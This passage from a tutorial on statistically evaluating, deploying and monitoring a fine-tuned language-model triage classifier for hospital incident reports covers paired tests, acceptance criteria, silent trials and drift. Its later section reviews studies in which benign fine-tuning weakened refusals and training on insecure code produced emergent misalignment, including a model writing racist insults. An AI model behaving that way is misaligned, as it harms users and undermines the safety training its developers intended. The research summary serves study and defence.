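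$$1 + \rho\,(B-1)$$

$\rho$ is the share of the variation in the model's correctness that comes from differences between people. Suppose the 40 urgent reports came from ten people who wrote four each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.3, so the 40 reports carry as much information as about 31 independent ones. Anglin found that the interval also has to account for the small number of people, which lowers the effective sample size to 23. The interval for 36 correct out of 40 then widens from 77–96% to 72–97%.

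Another method is to draw whole groups at random, as Li did with questions that shared an article. This works poorly when there are few groups. In one of Anglin's simulations, with fewer than 20 people and about 30 texts per person, the method's intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

Overall recall can hide poor performance on one group. Suppose 33 of the 40 urgent reports came from intensive care, and the model found 27 of those (82%) but only 3 of the 7 from other wards (43%). The model may depend on the bed codes, but the interval for recall on the other wards runs from 16% to 75%. If recall were the same everywhere, a gap at least this large in this direction would still occur by chance about one time in 20, so a team that checks ten subgroups should expect such a gap fairly often. The hospital should treat the gap as a reason to collect more urgent reports from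 the other wards, and should not yet claim that the model works or fails there.

Subgroup error rates also need the right denominator. Lee and colleagues report severe under-triage in 1.14% of all visits by infants and 0.51% of all visits by children aged one to five. If infants were more often severely ill, their rate would be higher even if the model recognised severe illness equally well at both ages. Dividing by the number of urgent visits in each age group would show whether the model misses severe illness more often in infants.

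### Comparing two models on the same reports

Suppose the fine-tuned model finds 30 of the 40 urgent reports and the prompted model finds 28. Comparing their confidence intervals wastes information, because both models classified the same reports. McNemar's test uses only the reports on which they differ.

| | Prompted model found it | Prompted model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model found it | 26 | 4 |
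| Fine-tuned model missed it | 2 | 8 |

The 26 reports that both found and the 8 that both missed say nothing about which model is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other six reports would be as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2, in either direction, is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{6}{4}+\binom{6}{5}+\binom{6}{6}}{2^6} = \frac{44}{64} \approx 0.69$$

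So the test gives no reason to prefer either model. If all six differing cases had favoured the fine-tuned model, the p-value would have been 0.03. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses this exact calculation when fewer than 25 cases differ and an approximation when more do.

More data may still leave the result unclear. If the hospital pooled its training and validation reports, as suggested earlier, and found the same proportions among 160 urgent reports, the split would be 16 to 8, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The team should test urgent and routine reports separately, because a single test on all reports mostly compares false alarms.

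The triage study had enough cases to show a clear difference in severe errors, with 143 for XGBoost and 97 for Qwen. Even if the two models never made a severe error on the same child, which is the least favourable case for finding a difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 times.

McNemar's test compares two trained models, and a new random seed could change the result. Khan and Misri found that 20 passes over 564 examples gave an accuracy 1.9 points higher than four passes, but two ordinary runs with different seeds differed by 2.3 points. A team has to repeat both ways of training to show that one is better than the other.

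### Using a test set more than once

Picking a model by its test result inflates that result, just as picking one by its validation score inflates the validation score. Suppose the hospital tested 20 models that all had a true recall of 75%. If their errors were independent, the best model would find about 35 of the 40 urgent reports on average, an apparent recall of 87%. Models trained on the same data tend to miss the same reports, so the real inflation would be smaller. The confidence interval doesn't account for this inflation, because its formula assumes one model and one test.

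Li disclosed using the same test questions twice. Before any model had made a prediction on them, Li registered four criteria for success on the Open Science Framework, a website for recording research plans. The first model met the criteria. Li then built a second model for release and, before testing it, registered an amendment listing three design choices influenced by the first result. The second model also met the criteria. The test questions and their labels had also been public for years, so the original Qwen model may have been trained on them.

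The hospital's reports are private, which removes that last risk. If the model fails the final test and the team changes it, the team needs new test reports. At 40 reports a day, the next 800 arrive in 20 days, and about 40 of them will be urgent. The experts would have to label all 800, because labelling only the reports that the new model flags would hide every urgent report it missed.

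## Putting the classifier into use and checking it afterwards

A model that does well on 800 stored reports may still fail in daily use, and staff may not notice once they rely on it. The examples in this section assume a model with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, which is better than the model in the first section.

### Acceptance criteria

Before the final test, the hospital should write down what the model has to achieve and who decides what happens if it falls short. Otherwise a team whose model finds 33 urgent reports when it needed 34 will be tempted to argue that one of the missed reports was never urgent.

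With only 40 urgent reports in the test, any pass mark for recall will reject some good models or accept some poor ones. The table gives a model's chance of passing under each of two marks.

| True recall | Must find 37 of 40 | Must find 34 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42% | 90% |
| 80% | 3% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.5% | 10% |

The stricter mark would reject a model with a true recall of 90% more than half the time. The looser one would accept nearly three in ten models with a true recall of 80%. If the hospital chooses the stricter mark, it should also limit the number of attempts, even if it uses new reports each time, because there is about a 13% chance that at least one of five models with a true recall of 80% would pass.

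False alarms are easier to judge because the test has 760 routine reports. If the limit is 53 false alarms (7%), a model with a true rate of 5% will almost always pass, and one with a rate of 10% almost never will. The hospital should also set minimum results for the edited pairs and for reports from another hospital, since a model that relies on bed codes could pass everything else.

### Testing the version that will run

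The final test should use the complete program the hospital will install, including the prompt format, the numerical precision of the weights, the threshold and the parser, which is the code that turns the model's output into a label. A parser that searches for the word "urgent" will also find it in "not urgent". If the parser can't read an answer, the program should send the report to a person instead of filing it as routine.

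Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, describes a parser error that led the paper's first version to report, wrongly, that a model's safety had collapsed after training on legal texts. The study measured how often fine-tuned models refused harmful requests by searching their answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". This model often wrote its refusals with curly apostrophes, and the parser missed them because it searched only for straight ones. The model appeared to answer 70.2% of the harmful requests, but the figure fell to 10.2% once Paramkusham corrected the parser.

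The same study shows how a small difference in code can change the model itself. Paramkusham wanted to add half of one LoRA update, $B_2A_2$, to another, $B_1A_1$. The first program combined the matrices before multiplying them:

$$(B_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}B_2)(A_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}A_2) = B_1A_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}B_1A_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}B_2A_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}B_2A_2$$

The faulty version of the program gave the second update a quarter of its weight instead of half, introduced two unwanted terms, and dropped part of the update. With this version, the two models that normally refused harmful requests answered 9.1 percentage points more of them on average than before the merge. With the correct version, the increase was 1.3 points.

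If the team compresses a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 after testing it, to fit a cheaper computer, the scores will shift slightly and some reports near the threshold will be classified differently. The team should compress the model first, then set the threshold on validation data, then run the final test. After installation, the team can send the test reports through the live system and compare each score with the one stored from the final test. A large difference means the hospital has installed something other than what it tested.

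### A silent trial, then a limited role

In a silent trial, the model scores new reports as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores and work as before. This can expose problems that don't show up in stored reports, such as half-finished forms, details that a nurse adds an hour later, or a ward whose reports never reach the program.

At 40 reports a day, a trial needs about ten weeks to collect 145 urgent reports, enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within five points. Experts have to label the reports without seeing the model's scores or the decisions that staff made. The results might look like this:

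| Urgent reports | Model flagged | Model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff caught | 113 | 10 |
| Staff missed | 17 | 5 |

The model found 130 of the 145 urgent reports and staff found 123. If the model replaced the staff's reading, the hospital would miss 15 urgent reports, 10 of which staff now catch. If the hospital kept both, it would miss five. The model's 90% recall does not by itself show how much the hospital gains by keeping the human readers.

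A silent trial needs an exception for reports that the model flags but staff have already filed as routine. Someone outside the trial should read these the same day, because the hospital can't leave a faulty pump in use to keep the trial data clean. The trial should still record the staff's original decision.

Gupta's comparison with a commercial purchasing system showed that live results can be much worse than test results. Gupta used the share of suggestions that reviewers accept, and even this may overstate accuracy, because reviewers see each suggestion before they judge it. At the hospital, an acceptance rate would also cover only the alarms and would not count missed reports.

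If the silent trial goes well, the hospital can give the model more influence in steps:

| Role | What happens to an urgent report the model misses |
|---|---|
| Staff read everything, then recheck reports the model flagged | staff may still catch it on the first reading |
| Staff read everything the same day, flagged reports first | it waits a few hours |
| Staff read flagged reports daily and the rest weekly | it may wait a week |
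| Staff read only flagged reports and a sample of the rest | probably nobody reads it |

The hospital should repeat the measurement at each step, because people may change how they work. If nurses start to skim reports that the model hasn't flagged, the hospital will miss more than five of 145, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Finding the reports the model missed

Suppose the hospital reaches the last step and receives 10,000 reports over about eight months, 500 of them urgent. The model flags 450 of the urgent reports and 475 routine ones. That leaves 9,075 unflagged reports, of which 50, or about one in 180, are urgent.

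If experts read a random 500 of the unflagged reports, they will find about three urgent ones on average, and about 6% of the time they will find none. If they find three, they would estimate that the model missed about 54 in all, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 159. Its recall could therefore be from 74% to 96%.

Sampling by score finds more of the misses for the same amount of reading. The hospital divides the unflagged reports into bands by score and reads a larger share of those just below the threshold:

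| Score | Unflagged reports | Urgent among them | Reports read | Urgent reports found (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 35 | 300 | 10.5 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Lowest | 6,075 | 5 | 100 | 0.1 |

The experts now find about 11 missed reports instead of three. To estimate the total number of misses, they have to allow for having read different shares of the bands:

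$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of unflagged reports in band $h$, $n_h$ is the number read and $m_h$ is how many of those were urgent. If the experts found ten urgent reports in the top band, one in the middle and none in the lowest, the estimate would be 1,000 × 10/300 + 2,000 × 1/100 = 53.

This division increases the number of urgent reports found more than it improves the estimate. The standard error falls only from 29 missed reports to 24, because each urgent report found in the lowest band would add 61 to the estimate. Reading 180, 140 and 180 reports from the three bands would find only about seven urgent ones but lower the standard error to 21. The first division is better for learning what kinds of report the model misses, and the second is better for estimating recall. Reading only the top band would find the most, about 17, but none of the 15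 that the model missed in the other two bands.

The experts shouldn't see the model's scores while they read. If seeing "routine" on the screen led them to overlook half of the urgent reports in the sample, the hospital would estimate about 25 misses instead of 50, and a recall of 95% instead of 90%. Mixing a hundred flagged reports into the sample, without marking them, keeps the experts from assuming that every report is routine.

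Staff may also learn of misses from complaints, equipment checks or a second report of the same fault. These cases are worth collecting to learn about the model's errors, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate because nobody knows how many other misses went unnoticed.

### Drift and retraining

Drift is a change in the reports, or in what counts as urgent, after the hospital has trained the model. A new form, a new type of pump or a revised label guide can cause it. The hospital can easily track the number of alarms, the distribution of scores and the share of reports from each ward, and a sudden change in any of them is worth investigating.

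Monthly alarm counts can miss a serious fall in recall. In 30 days, the hospital receives 1,200 reports, and the model raises about 111 alarms. If its recall fell from 90% to 70%, it would raise about 99. The monthly count varies by about ten anyway, so nobody would have reason to notice. Only labelled reports can show a fall in recall, so the hospital should spread its blind readings over the year instead of doing them all at once. It should also read extra reports from a ward as soon as that ward changes its form.

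Nurses confirm or reject every alarm, so everyday use produces new labels, but training on them can bias the next model. If the hospital trained only on the 925 flagged reports, almost half of which are urgent, the new model would give ordinary reports scores that were far too high. If it added the 9,075 unflagged reports as "routine", it would mislabel the 50 urgent ones that the old model missed, and the new model would learn to repeat those mistakes. The unflagged reports that experts have read blind are safer to train on, provided the hospital allows for how it sampled them, but it can't then use the same reports to test the new model.

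A retrained model needs a new test because, even if its recall is the same, it may miss different reports from the ones staff have learned to watch for. The hospital should run the old and new versions on the same new reports, and keep the old one installed in case it has to switch back. A changed prompt or threshold also needs a new test. After an update to the software that runs the model, scoring the stored reports again and confirming that the results haven't changed may be enough.

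Each retrained model needs to be tested on new reports, which limits how often retraining makes sense. A test on 800 reports uses every report that arrives in 20 days, so if a hospital retrained monthly, its experts would have to read two-thirds of all incoming reports. It is more realistic to retrain once a year, or when the blind readings show a decline.

### What fine-tuning does to a model's other behaviour

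Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14,624 ordinary questions and answers. They repeated this with two datasets and five random seeds, then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. With every dataset, both models fulfilled substantially more of the requests after training. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes over one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

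One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked a user for asking it to insult Asian students, but wrote racist insults when the researchers ran the same request again. Llama was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on human-written answers to the same questions. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the content or style of the training examples rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

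*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested 357 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers used LoRA to train on 1,000 harmless examples, translated into eight other languages. The table shows how often three of the smallest models complied with harmful requests in English.

| Model | Before training | Trained in English | Trained in Hindi |
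|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 36.5% |

The Qwen model may have complied less only because it got worse in general, since it also answered fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues used a setting that made the LoRA updates strong. With updates scaled to a quarter of that strength, Gemma's rate after English training was 44.1%, still well above its starting rate.

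Paramkusham's training data were closer to classification and included medical multiple-choice questions and financial sentences labelled by sentiment. The changes were mostly smaller across 216 runs with three models of 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters. The two models that normally refused harmful requests answered 3.3 percentage points more of them on average after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest rise, from 1.5% to 11.8%, was in Gemma 2 2B after medical training. Gemma's score on a test of common misconceptions also fell, from 0.531 to 0.462, while Llama's rose slightly after legal or financial training.

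Adding "safety" data to the training set raised the share of harmful requests the two models answered by another 9.6 percentage points on average, probably because most of the added conversations were helpful answers, not refusals. These figures count every response without a refusal phrase as an answer, even if it was useless, so they overstate how much real help the models gave.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied a more extreme effect called emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure computer code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both random seeds. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training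 earlier avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Training on reckless medical advice had a broader effect. All 12 models trained on it did worse on the same test of harmful attitudes, and early stopping could not prevent this without giving up more than 10% of the task performance. The test overlaps with the subject of the training because both concern people's safety. A hospital that trains a model on correctly labelled incident reports is doing something quite different, so these results are weak evidence that it faces the same danger.

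The side effects matter most when the fine-tuned model also writes text that people read. If a company uses the same weights to screen users' requests and to answer them, it should repeat its safety tests after every round of training, with several seeds, and have people read some of the answers. If the hospital's model outputs only a score, it can't write a harmful reply, and the measurements of missed reports and false alarms cover the errors that matter. If the hospital also asks the model for a sentence explaining each alarm, the model could write something harmful that those measurements wouldn't catch. With LoRA, the hospital can keep the trained matrices separate and switch them off whenever the model writes text, which restores the original weights.

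### What EU law requires and the FDA recommends

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. As of December 2026, the amended Act is in force, but these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are covered by the product laws in Annex I.

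The European Commission's *Article 10* page covers most of the data preparation described in earlier sections. Developers of high-risk systems must manage how they collect and label data, look for biases and identify gaps. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Testing a classifier on another hospital's reports would help show whether it meets that requirement there.

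*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life but sets no minimum. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures they used. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as would happen if the hospital trained on its model's own "routine" labels. Technical standards should eventually add detail, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

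The hospital would need legal advice on whether its classifier is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications and safety components of products. A tool for sorting internal incident reports does not clearly match them. Under the 2026 regulation, a system has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it only makes a service more efficient. The hospital should therefore write down what it intends the model to do.

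Retraining could also change the hospital's legal position. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If its developer intended it for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued final recommendations on updating medical devices that contain AI, titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). They let a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its application to sell a device. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce it, and its possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may still need one (Mondaq, *FDA Issues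 Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The guidance concerns devices that go through FDA review, which a hospital's internal sorting tool may not need. But the hospital could write a similar plan for its own use:

| Part of the plan | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | retrain on new reports, with the same classes and label guide |
| Reason to make it | blind readings suggest that recall has fallen below 80% |
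| Test | old and new versions on the next 800 reports, with the original pass marks |
| Introduction | two weeks of silent running, with the old version still in use |
| Possible harm | the new version misses a kind of report that the old one caught |
| Outside the plan | a new class, another hospital, or an end to human review of alarms |
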